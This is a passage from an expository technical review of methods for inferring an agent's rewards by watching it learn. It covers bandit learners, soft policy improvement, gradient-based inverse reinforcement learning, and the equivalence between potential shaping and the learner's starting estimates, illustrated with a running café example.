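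So it isn't enough that a learner explores. Her next choice has to depend on what she has found so far, and the observer has to know how. (How much this limits the claim for no-regret learners in general is the subject of a later section.)

### Simulated learners, batteries and genes

Guo and colleagues simulated learners that chose between two options with average rewards of 1 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulations ran for 500 to 5,000 rounds at two levels of caution ($\alpha$ = 0.15 and 0.25). The more cautious learner had more regret, and the observer estimated its rewards more accurately. When they plotted the average squared error against regret, the results for both levels fell on nearly the same line. Doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. In a test with four options, the worst ones were the hardest to estimate because the learner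 tried them least.

A more practical test concerned battery charging. Engineers have many charging protocols to compare, and testing one can mean running a battery until it wears out, so they use bandit algorithms that concentrate the trials on promising protocols. Someone who later has only the list of trials might still want to know how long batteries last under all the protocols, including those the algorithm rarely tested.

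Guo and colleagues took lifetimes from a mixture of real experiments and physical simulations, ran an upper-confidence-bound algorithm on them and gave the observer only the sequence of trials. With 20 protocols, whose lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 charging cycles in the high-temperature setting, the estimates improved as the sequence grew longer. A protocol with a similar lifetime at both temperatures was easier to estimate in the low-temperature setting, where lifetimes ranged only from 901 to 962 cycles. Its lifetime was closer to the best one there, so the algorithm tried it more often. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with data on fruit-fly genes that affect how well a flu virus replicates. The error for one gene they tracked was nearly the same whether the search covered 100 genes or 400.

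In all these tests, the observer knew exactly which algorithm had made the choices. That is realistic for engineers rereading the log of their own search. It is much less realistic for the colleague in the café example, who would have to guess how the office worker decides when to stop going to a café.

### Reading the learner's beliefs

People also explore partly at random, and so do many algorithms. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study such learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* and try to infer how large the learner currently *believes* each gap to be, rather than how large it is. After three bad lunches at A, for example, the office worker may wrongly believe that B is better, and a colleague who wants to predict where she will eat tomorrow needs to know that belief. The elimination method also starts from a belief, since it recovers the difference between the learner's own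 averages. That difference can be used to estimate the true gap only because the learner keeps trying an option until those averages are probably accurate.

The best-known random learner uses *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution for each option's average reward, draws one value at random from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. As a result, it chooses each option with exactly the probability that, on its evidence so far, that option is the best. There is no simple formula for this probability, so Petriconi and colleagues work with a family of learners that approximate it. These choose option $a$ with probability

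$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $\mu_a$ is what the learner believes the option's average to be, and $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty about that. The function $v$ rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards. He applies the inverse of $v$ to each probability and multiplies by $\sigma_a$, which gives $\mu_a - \kappa$. The threshold is the same for every option, so it cancels when he subtracts one option from another:

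$$\mu_A - \mu_B = \sigma_A\,v^{-1}(q_A) - \sigma_B\,v^{-1}(q_B).$$

The observer can work out the learner's uncertainty about each option by counting how often the learner has tried it. In the model, rewards follow a normal distribution with a known variance, so the uncertainty doesn't depend on how the tries turned out.

Suppose C has closed, and the office worker has eaten at A 24 times and at B 8 times. If her rewards and her initial beliefs both have a variance of 1, her uncertainties are $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ for A and $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$ for B. Suppose also that she now chooses A with probability 80 per cent. If $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $v^{-1}$ is 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B, so she believes A is better by $0.84 \times (0.2 + 0.33)$, or about 0.45.

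This calculation becomes unstable as she settles, because the curve $v$ is nearly flat at both ends, where a large difference in belief makes only a tiny difference to the probability. If the colleague puts the probability at 79 per cent when it is really 80, he estimates the gap as 0.43 instead of 0.45. If he puts it at 98.9 per cent when it is really 99.9, he estimates the gap as 1.22 instead of 1.65. If he never sees her at B and puts the probability of B at zero, the formula gives an infinite gap.

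Petriconi and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability. They use only the rounds in which the learner chooses something other than its most frequent choice overall, and in which both that option and the most frequent one have at least the minimum probability. Raising the minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to estimate from. Once the learner has settled, hardly any rounds qualify. This makes it hard for an observer to estimate the true gaps, because the learner's beliefs are easiest to infer early on, when they are least accurate, and its choices barely vary by the time its beliefs are accurate.

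An observer sees only one choice per round, so he has to estimate the probabilities. This is simplest when the learner updates its beliefs after every batch of choices instead of after each one, because the probabilities then stay fixed within a batch and he can estimate them from frequencies. With four options and 20,000 rounds, the paper's formula implies that batches of 500 let him estimate every probability to within about 9 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, and batches of 2,000 to within about 4. But larger batches make the learner slower to react to what it finds.

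In simulations with four options, an observer who knew the exact probabilities recovered the learner's beliefs almost perfectly. When the observer had to estimate them from batches, larger batches generally gave smaller errors. Petriconi and colleagues also applied the formula to three learners that don't quite follow it. Of these, Thompson sampling had the smallest errors with two or four options. With eight options the overall errors were very small, but they warn against taking this as a success, because few rounds met the minimum probability of 40 per cent for both options and every other round counted as having no error.

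When a person makes one choice at a time, a window of recent choices is the closest substitute for a batch. Petriconi and colleagues tried windows of 20, 50 and 100 choices. The estimated probabilities generally became more accurate as the learner settled, but by then there were fewer rounds in which to use them. The researchers offer no guarantee for this method because the learner's probabilities can change within a window.

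### When options have features in common

The office worker learns nothing about C from her lunches at B. Many real options are related, though, and someone who dislikes one slow three-hour film may well dislike another. Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, studied options with $d$ numerical features each. An option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, so the observer needs to find only the $d$ weights to predict how much the learner would like any option, including ones the learner has never tried.

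The learner works in phases. In each one, it tries the remaining options according to a plan, estimates the weights from that phase's rewards, and drops every option that seems more than $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. It then halves $\varepsilon$ and starts a longer phase. An option dropped in the latest phase passed the previous test, where the threshold was $4\varepsilon$ in terms of the current $\varepsilon$, so its gap from the best option is roughly between $2\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$. The observer picks $d$ such options that differ from the best one in well-separated directions, assigns them all the same gap from that range, and solves for the weights.

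The accuracy improves much faster than with unrelated options. Guha and colleagues proved that the relative error in the weights shrinks like $T^{-(\omega-1)/(2\omega)}$, where $\omega$ is a number above 1 that describes how smoothly the options are arranged around the best one. If $\omega$ is 2, going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million reduces the error by a factor of 10, compared with 1.4 for unrelated options and an efficient learner. If $\omega$ is very large, the reduction approaches a factor of 100, which is close to the best that any observer could achieve.

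The difference arises because comparing nearly tied options now also gives information about all the other options. The learner compares good options more finely in each phase, and each comparison narrows down the weights. The observer can then use the weights to calculate the gap of an option that the learner dropped long ago. But this requires a dense set of options with suitable ones close to the best, which three cafés would not provide. The observer must also know the best option and its reward, and that the learner used this particular algorithm.

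In simulations with 4,000 options and six to eight features, the error shrank at close to the fastest possible rate. Guha and colleagues also derived features and users' weights from film ratings on MovieLens and music reviews on Amazon, then simulated the learner's choices for ten randomly selected users. The observer's relative error averaged 29 per cent for films and 13 per cent for music with two features, and 50 and 40 per cent with eight. Those errors are large, but the observer could hardly have done much better, since even the learner, which saw every reward, had errors of 46 and 59 per cent with eight features.

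Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards*, discard an initial "burn-in" phase and fit their model to the later choices. Their learner faces a different context in each round, such as a different user to recommend something to. Even a settled policy involves many different comparisons, so the observer can do without the noisy early choices. The office worker has the same three options every day, so if her colleague discarded her early choices, he would be left with only her choices of A.

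### Which learners are easiest to help?

An observer may want to help the learner as well as understand her. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) imagined a robot that chooses on a person's behalf. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person sees the reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it has to infer from her suggestions what she has learned about the options.

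If a person already knew what she liked and only made occasional random mistakes, a robot could always choose the option she had suggested most often, and its expected total regret would stay finite however long they continued. A person who has to learn by herself cannot guarantee this, because for any strategy there are problems in which regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. So an observer who only needs to know which option is best may do better watching someone who has already settled. Watching someone learn is more useful when the observer wants to know how much worse the other options are.

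The same robot can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Suppose she always suggests the option with the best average so far, and the better of two options happens to disappoint her early on. She then suggests the other one, the robot chooses it, and she gets no further evidence about the first. Chan and colleagues proved that she and the robot can get stuck on the worse option forever. A robot that knows she is learning can avoid this by occasionally choosing neglected options for her and watching how her suggestions change.

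The people who are best at learning alone are not necessarily the easiest for a robot to help. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses among options that may or may not give a reward, and a person who sees the results suggests what to choose next. If she follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, she suggests the same option after a reward and a different one at random otherwise. This is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, because she leaves even the best option whenever it gives no reward, and so never stops wasting tries on bad ones. But the robot can infer the result of every try from her next suggestion. If it last chose A and she now suggests A, then A gave a reward. The robot can therefore do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

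Chan and colleagues tested this with four options and 50 rounds. They simulated the person with several learning strategies and trained a neural network to play the robot. With the robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, while the best of the unassisted strategies had 3.2. They also measured how much information the first five suggestions gave about which option was best, across 12 strategies. Strategies that gave more information tended to have lower regret with the robot's help, with a correlation of −0.82.

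Learners with more deterministic strategies tended to be easier to help. The opposite is true of a settled agent, who must act somewhat randomly for an observer to see her choose anything but her favourite. A learner tries inferior options anyway, so extra randomness only obscures her response to each reward, which the observer needs to see clearly.

To help, the robot also needed a correct model of how the person learned. One of the simulated people suggested the option with the best average so far 90 per cent of the time and otherwise suggested one at random. A robot trained to help someone like that raised her total reward over the 50 rounds by 2.1. A robot that assumed she already knew what she liked lowered it by 4.0, and one that assumed she was a Thompson sampler lowered it by 2.2. An observer who assumed that she already knew her preferences also had a worse estimate of the rewards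 after watching five of her choices than before seeing any.

These experiments used simple algorithms in place of people, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know which strategies real people use. In a review written seven years later, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to account for people still learning what they like, but worries that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting. Chan also thinks a small application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

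## What do successive changes in a policy reveal?

When the office worker stops going to C, her colleague can tell when she made the decision and count the lunches that led to it. Such clear events are rare in tasks with many states. Someone learning to drive on a racing circuit gradually brakes later before one bend and earlier before another, and may never permanently stop using any action. An observer can still compare her policy before and after some practice and ask which reward function would make the change an improvement.

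*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces this problem with a story about a board game. Alice learns the game by playing her grandfather until she can beat him. Her friend Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches her improve. The question is whether he can work out the aim of the game and go on to beat them both. Because Alice makes mistakes and corrects them, Bob can see what to avoid, whereas an expert would show him only good moves.

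### Working back from one improvement

To answer the question, Bob has to assume something about how Alice improves. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner values some randomness, like the Boltzmann agents described earlier, and makes *soft improvements*. She works out how good each action would be if she followed her old policy, $\pi_1$, from then on. Call this value $Q_1(s,a)$. Her new policy, $\pi_2$, picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_1(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on randomness. Taking logarithms gives

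$$\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s) = Q_1(s,a) - c(s).$$

The term $c(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The new policy therefore reveals the old policy's action values, up to an unknown constant in each state.

The old policy's values also satisfy an equation that links them to the rewards:

$$Q_1(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'\mid s')\big(Q_1(s',a') - \lambda\log\pi_1(a'\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

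Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s) + \gamma\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D(s')] + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

Here $D(s')$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two policies in the next state: the average of $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the old policy's choices. It measures how much the policy has changed there, and is zero if it hasn't. An observer can calculate the first two terms if he knows both policies, $\lambda$, the discount factor and where each action tends to lead. He doesn't know $c$, but the two terms that contain it are potential shaping, so he can find the reward up to shaping.

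Suppose café B is next to a square where the office worker can buy an ice cream on her way back or walk on. Lunch is worth 1 at A and 0.5 at B, an ice cream is worth 1, and walking on is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. At first she tosses a coin for each choice. After one soft improvement, she buys an ice cream on 88 per cent of her visits to the square and eats at B on 63 per cent of days. But she valued B as if she would keep tossing a coin in the square, so her choice of café doesn't yet take into account that she now buys an ice cream more often.

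Her colleague can allow for it before she does. He can infer from her lunches that B looked better to her by $0.5\log(63/37)$, or about 0.26, and the divergence term adds 0.20. He can therefore predict that she will come to value B 0.46 above A and eat there on 71 per cent of days, as she does after her next improvement. If he had assumed that 63 per cent was her settled choice, he would have underestimated how much she likes going to B.

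He still can't tell whether she goes there for the food or for the square. Jacq and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged, so he would learn no more about this from her later improvements. Once she has settled, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the same, the divergence is zero, and the equation becomes the one that Cao and colleagues derived for a settled Boltzmann agent. Both equations leave one number per state free. So watching this kind of learner improve reveals nothing about her rewards that unlimited observation of her settled policy would not. But he doesn't have to wait for her to settle, and if her randomness fades as she does, he also sees choices that she will later stop making.

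An observer who knows that rewards depend only on the state can improve on his first answer by looking for a state-only reward function that differs from it only by shaping. Jacq and colleagues tried this on a small grid and recovered every square's reward up to a small constant.

### Steps along the gradient

Learners don't always improve at each step, and people often get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner moves in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can overshoot and leave her worse off.

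In their model, a list of adjustable numbers, $\theta$, determines the policy. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer knows, such as a driver's time, fuel use and near misses, and he wants to find the weights, $w$. Each step the learner takes is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t\,G_t\,w,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the *learning rate*, which scales the step. $G_t$ is a table with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the feature's expected discounted total changes as that parameter increases. The observer can estimate the table from the learner's behaviour without knowing her rewards. If he also knows the parameters and the learning rate, every row gives him a linear equation in the weights. With more equations than weights, he can choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors:

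$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2\,G_t^{\top}G_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t \eta_t\,G_t^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

The inverse exists unless some combination of features has no effect on any of the observed steps. Potential shaping is such a combination, so the method can give a single answer only if the observer's list of features excludes it.

In the café example, suppose each café has a parameter and the office worker chooses a café with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The gradient for each café is the probability of going there times the difference between its reward and her average reward. If she starts by choosing all three equally often, her average is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, A's parameter rises by $\frac13 \times 0.5$, or 0.17, B's stays the same and C's falls by 0.17. Her colleague divides these changes by a third and gets 0.5, 0 and −0.5. From one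 step, he learns both gaps between the cafés' rewards, but not the overall level of the rewards.

He owes this to knowing her learning rule. If he knew only that she was a no-regret learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved, he could be sure of learning which café was best but not the full rewards. (Developers train most AI models by gradient steps, and a later section asks whether those steps reveal anything about the models' values.)

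### As the steps shrink

When the learner reaches the best policy, she stops moving and the equations become

$$G\,w = 0.$$

Equations like this, with zero on one side, are *homogeneous*. If $w$ satisfies them, so do $2w$, $-w$ and a vector of zeros. At best, they determine the weights up to a common multiple.

Suppose a driver chooses a cruising speed and cares only about time and fuel. She settles on a speed at which going slightly faster would burn an extra 0.2 litres of fuel per minute saved. An observer can infer that she values a minute as much as 0.2 litres, but he can't tell how much she cares about either. If he had seen her speed up while she was still learning, and had known her learning rate, he could also have inferred how much she cares from the size of the change.

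If the observer doesn't know the learning rates, he can't recover the scale of the driver's weights even while she is learning, because doubling all the rates and halving all the weights would produce the same steps. In this case, Ramponi and colleagues estimate the rates and weights together, and rescale the weights before comparing them with the true ones. But the direction of a step does show whether the driver likes or hates saving time and fuel, whereas the homogeneous equations alone would fit either preference equally well.

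The settled driver at least reveals a trade-off, because her best speed lies between two extremes, but the office worker reveals none. As she comes to choose A every day, the probabilities of B and C approach zero, and so does every entry in $G$. In the limit, the equations reduce to $0 = 0$, so any rewards satisfy them.

The changes become hard to detect well before then. With the learning rate still at 1, her first step raises A's share of lunches from 33 to 39 per cent. If she kept each policy fixed for long enough, her colleague would need to watch about 570 lunches under each for the change to be twice its standard error. If she had already reached 98 per cent at A, 1.5 per cent at B and 0.5 per cent at C, her next step would raise A's share to only 98.04 per cent, and he would need to watch about 1.1 million lunches under each policy to detect the change as reliably.

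Ramponi and colleagues' guarantee has the same feature. For one observed step and a particular kind of policy, they proved that the error in the weights is at most proportional to $1/(\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the amount of data and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $G$. This singular value measures how strongly the step responds to the combination of weights that affects it least. In the café example, once we exclude changes to the overall level of rewards, $\sigma_{\min}$ falls towards zero as she settles, so the bound grows without limit.

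The earliest steps can be too noisy to use. In tests with simulated robots, Ramponi and colleagues discarded the first ten for this reason.

### Does a better score mean the right reward?

Jacq and colleagues first tested their method on a grid with a learner that began with random moves and made one soft improvement to its policy. Its score rose from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward function, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the best possible.

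In a harder test, the observer had to estimate each policy from only 1,000 of its moves. He then searched for one reward function that would explain all the changes, allowing for different shaping at each change. He always assumed soft improvements, although three of the four learners used other methods, and he assumed that $\lambda$ was 0.7, while scoring used 0.3. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

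| How the learner's policy changed | Changes observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of uniform and best policies | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners. His lower average against Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values from individual moves, was well within the variation between runs. (A later section covers cases in which assuming the wrong learning rule costs much more.)

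The same method worked on three of four simulated robots. Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed score was 0 and its last was 1. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 1.54 on a robot arm called Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Hopper often fell over early in training and stayed down, and they suspect that the method wrongly assigned reward to lying on the ground.

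These successes are less surprising than they sound, because Jacq and colleagues stopped the learner before it had finished learning, then started the observer from a copy of the learner's last policy and gave him another two million steps of practice. To beat the learner, he only needed an inferred reward that led to further improvement. A high score can't show that he had found the true reward, because the inferred reward could still differ from it by potential shaping.

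A NeurIPS reviewer raised this objection to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi et al., 2020), noting that the robot tests showed only that optimising the inferred reward also scored well on the original one. The reviewer suggested comparing the weights themselves, or trying several reward functions in the same environment, and later accepted that an additional experiment had answered the concern.

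The paper does compare recovered weights with the true ones on a grid with five regions, whose true weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer came close to these after one learning step when there was enough data to estimate the gradient well, but needed several steps when each provided only five short trajectories. The method also recovered the weights when the learner used Q-learning or soft improvements instead of gradient steps, whereas Jacq and colleagues' method failed to recover them from a gradient learner. This is better evidence than the robot scores, although it comes from a small environment in which the observer knew the right features.

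The reviewers also had doubts about the robot tests. The gradient method succeeded on Hopper, where the earlier method had failed, but it started with informative features, while the earlier method had to learn a reward function from scratch. Two reviewers found it hard to explain why agents trained on the inferred reward did better for a time than the learner that had the true one. Several wanted a comparison with copying the learner's latest behaviour, or with applying an ordinary method for experts to that behaviour. Without such a comparison, the robot tests don't show that using the changes in behaviour works better than using only the latest behaviour.

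### When the policy changes after every attempt

So far, the observer has had a good sample from each policy. But many learners change after every attempt, so he sees each policy only once. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) deal with this by grouping consecutive attempts into bundles and estimating one policy per bundle. They then train a neural network to find rewards that would explain the changes from one bundle to the next. Because the network can represent non-linear rewards, the observer doesn't need a list of features.

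Instead, he has to assume more about the learner. She must follow REINFORCE, a gradient rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. He must know her learning rate and observe all her states and actions. The learning rate also has to be small enough that the policies within a bundle are nearly the same.

A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error, where $B$ is the number of attempts in a bundle and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the policy can change between attempts. One term of the bound shrinks like $1/B$, while another, $4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, grows with $B$. In their experiment $B$ was 15 and $\gamma$ was 0.999, which makes the second term about 56,000 times $\varepsilon$. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$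 is less than about 1/56,000. The main evidence for bundling is therefore the experiment.

The learner in that experiment crossed a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 20, over squares that each carried a penalty of 2 to 5. After 5,000 attempts of 15 moves each, the inferred reward picked out the goal and the squares on the best path. A policy trained on it earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the learner's own. The rough shape of the reward was already emerging from the first 750 attempts alone. Across ten runs of the inference, the estimates varied most for squares the learner had seldom visited, such as the bottom-left corner.

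### Many learners, and rewards that change

Observing a single learner reveals how her reward changes along the path she takes, but not elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) combines evidence from many learners who have the same reward function but start in different places. Krishnamurthy wants to infer the objective of an adversary's radar from the way the radar adapts. The observer can't choose which settings the radar tries, so the method has to be *passive*.

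Each learner takes small, noisy gradient steps from a random starting point. The observer sees her policy parameters, $\theta_k$, and estimates each gradient, $g_k$, from the change between one setting and the next. He also keeps a position of his own, $x_k$, among the possible settings. In one version of the method, he moves it by the rule

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \mu\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{K(\theta_k - x_k)}{\rho(x_k)}\,g_k + \sqrt{\mu}\,n_k.$$

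The weight $K$ is large only when a learner's setting is close to the observer's own, so the observer gives little weight to gradients from elsewhere. Dividing by $\rho$, the density of the learners' starting points, corrects for having more evidence from some places than others. The step size $\mu$ is small, and $n_k$ is random noise.

The gradients push him towards better settings and the noise keeps him exploring. In the long run, he spends time at each setting in proportion to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $R$ is its expected reward. He can therefore estimate $R$, up to an added constant and an unknown scale, by recording how often he visits each setting and taking the logarithm of those frequencies. The scale is unknown because $\beta$ depends on the learners' step size.

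With this method, the observer doesn't need to know where actions lead. But he learns only how good each whole policy is for the learner, not which states or actions make it good, so he couldn't recalculate the policies' values if the environment changed. He also has to see the policy parameters themselves, which a log of someone's lunches wouldn't show.

In one simulation, 100,000 learners took 100 steps each on a reward function with two peaks. The observer's record closely matched that of a standard sampler that could measure the gradient at any point. When there are many parameters, few learners come close enough to the observer's position to be useful, so Krishnamurthy also gives a version that takes a weighted average of many gradients.

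Because the observer's step size never shrinks, he can keep adapting if the learners' reward function changes. Krishnamurthy analyses a reward function that jumps at random between several versions, without the learners or the observer knowing when. If the jumps are rare compared with the observer's steps, he can treat the reward as constant. If they happen at a similar rate, his movements follow whichever version currently applies. If they are much faster, he recovers only an average, weighted by how much of the time each version applies. If the learners' tastes switched between A and B this quickly, he would conclude that they mildly liked both, which might never be true.

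## When is a learning agent no easier to read than a settled one?

The methods in the last two sections recover rewards from learning, but a settled agent whose choices are still partly random also reveals a lot about its rewards. To compare the two fairly, an observer must watch both for equally long. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, made this comparison with simulated agents. Their observer started with a list of possible reward functions, all given equal probability, then watched either a settled Boltzmann agent or a learner attempt a task many times and updated the probabilities after each attempt. The observer saw the outcome of every action but not the agent's reward, and knew how the agent chose and learned.

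### Apples and bananas

In the simplest example, an agent has two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. The agent prefers one fruit, and the observer has to work out which one from two of the agent's choices.

The settled agent knows how often the fruits get swapped. If swaps are rare, it nearly always picks the action that usually produces its favourite fruit. If they happen half the time, both actions are equally likely to produce an apple, so it chooses at random whatever its taste, and the observer learns nothing.

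The learner starts with no view about either action, so it is equally likely to choose either one first. It then gets a fruit. If it likes the fruit, it becomes more likely to repeat the action, and if it doesn't, more likely to switch. The observer saw the fruit, so the second choice is evidence of the learner's taste, and this evidence is equally strong however often swaps happen.

For example, suppose the favourite fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1 and beta is 2. The learner values each action at zero until it tries it, and then at the average reward it has received from that action. After an action produces its favourite fruit, the learner repeats that action 88 per cent of the time. The settled agent picks the action that goes with its favourite fruit 98 per cent of the time if there are no swaps, and 50 per cent if swaps happen half the time. Two choices by the settled agent are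 more informative than two by the learner if swaps happen less than about 32 per cent of the time, and less informative if swaps are more frequent.

When swaps happen half the time, the learner reveals its preference by mistakenly repeating an action that led to an apple. It doesn't yet know that repeating the action makes another apple no more likely.

### When the settled agent reveals more

Giles and Chan then built an environment with four states, three actions and four possible reward functions. They chose reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so that a settled Boltzmann agent would behave identically under all of them. After watching 500 attempts by a learner with beta equal to 5, the observer was almost certain of the true reward function, but 500 attempts by the settled agent left him no closer to identifying it than at the start.

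The results were mixed in a more natural task, in which the agent crossed a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square was worth between 0 and 4, which made 25 possible reward functions. The agent sometimes slipped sideways. The learner revealed more than the settled agent when beta was 2, but less when beta was 10.

This result is surprising, because a less random settled policy should hide more. One possible explanation is that the observer had only 25 reward functions to choose from. A nearly deterministic agent that starts from many different squares shows clearly which reward it heads for from each, and a few such comparisons can rule out much of a short list. The learner may also have explored too little at the higher beta. Rawat and Rust explain that Q-learning, the method it used, is sure to find the true values only if the agent keeps trying every action in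 every state.

In small environments with randomly chosen connections between states, the learner revealed more in total at every size tested, usually within the first 30 attempts. But a single attempt by the settled agent was more informative than one by the learner. Giles and Chan explain that the settled agent keeps giving clear evidence about its best route, while the learner gives weaker evidence about many routes. A higher beta generally reduced the total information here, because the agent's behaviour revealed so little about inferior routes.

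The grid also provides some evidence that changes in behaviour help the observer. The Q-learner seemed to reveal more when it slipped more often. Giles and Chan suspect this is partly because it then took longer to settle and changed its behaviour more along the way.

### Mistaking a learner for a settled agent

The observer in these comparisons knew whether the agent was learning or settled. Giles and Chan also tested an observer on the grid who was wrong about this. He began by giving the true reward function a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts by a learner that he took to be settled, the probability had barely risen. The same happened when he took a settled agent to be learning.

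The learner's earliest attempts misled the observer most. As the learner approached its final policy, it behaved more like the settled agent he assumed it was, and his inferences improved. Experimenters commonly let people practise a task before recording them, and Giles and Chan see this result as a good reason to do so. An observer who has no model of learning would do well to discard the early data, even though this report's claim is that those data are the most valuable.

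The observer did much better when he knew that the agent was learning, even if he was wrong about some of the details. Giles and Chan used a family of learners that differ in how they judge an action. A number between 0 and 1 sets where each learner falls between relying on its current estimate of the next state's value and relying on the rewards it went on to receive. When the true number was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent if he assumed any value from 0 to 0.8. This is encouraging, but all the learners came from one family, and he always knew their beta and their starting estimates. They were also all simulated, so the comparison doesn't show whether real people reveal more while learning.

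### What did she expect at the start?

Knowing the learner's starting estimates may have mattered a great deal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that changing a learner's rewards can affect its behaviour in exactly the same way as changing its starting estimates.

The theorem concerns *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates the estimate by the rule

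$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent now thinks the action is worth and its previous estimate. The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets how far that estimate moves.

Take two Q-learners. The first receives rewards with potential shaping, so each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns it an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The second receives no shaping, but its starting estimate for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Suppose they have had the same experiences so far and the second learner's estimates are still higher by exactly $\Phi(s)$. After the next move, the bracket for the first learner is

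$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The bracket for the second is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big),$$

which is the same. Both estimates therefore move by the same amount and remain $\Phi(s)$ apart. Since this holds at the start, it holds after every move.

The difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. If both learners choose by comparing their estimates, as a Boltzmann agent does, they have the same probability of taking each action at every step. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to several related learning methods.

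The office worker in the earlier example returns from café B through a park. She might like lunch at B (0.5) and be indifferent to the walk (0), or she might dislike the lunch (−0.4) and enjoy the walk (1). The discount factor is 0.9. For simplicity, her learning rate is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one, and each day ends with the walk.

If she enjoys the walk and arrives with all her estimates at zero, she values B at −0.4 after her first lunch there. Then she takes the walk and learns it is worth 1. After her second lunch, she values B at −0.4 + 0.9, or 0.5.

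Now suppose she likes the lunch but arrives expecting the walk to be unpleasant, at −1. After her first lunch, she values B at 0.5 − 0.9, which is again −0.4. Then she takes the walk and finds it harmless. After her second lunch, she values B at 0.5. On any given day, she is as likely to go back to B in this case as in the previous one. Her colleague could therefore watch her from the day she arrived and not know whether she loves the park or had merely expected to dislike it.

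If he knew she had arrived with no expectations, he could tell whether she liked the lunch or the walk. Starting from zero, someone who liked the lunch would value B at 0.5 after one visit, so she would be more likely to go back the next day than someone who disliked the lunch and liked the walk.

Giles and Chan's observer had this kind of knowledge, because its model of the learners started with all estimates at zero, as the learners themselves did. This is probably how the observer could distinguish reward functions that differed only by shaping, although neither paper tested the idea. The learner in that test moved each estimate towards the total discounted reward it went on to receive, rather than using Q-learning, but Wiewiora's argument seems to carry over. From a state $s$ to the end of an attempt, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s)$ plus the discounted score of the final state.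 If that final score is zero, shaping lowers every total the learner receives from $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, which a different starting estimate can offset exactly. If it isn't zero, the match is only approximate.

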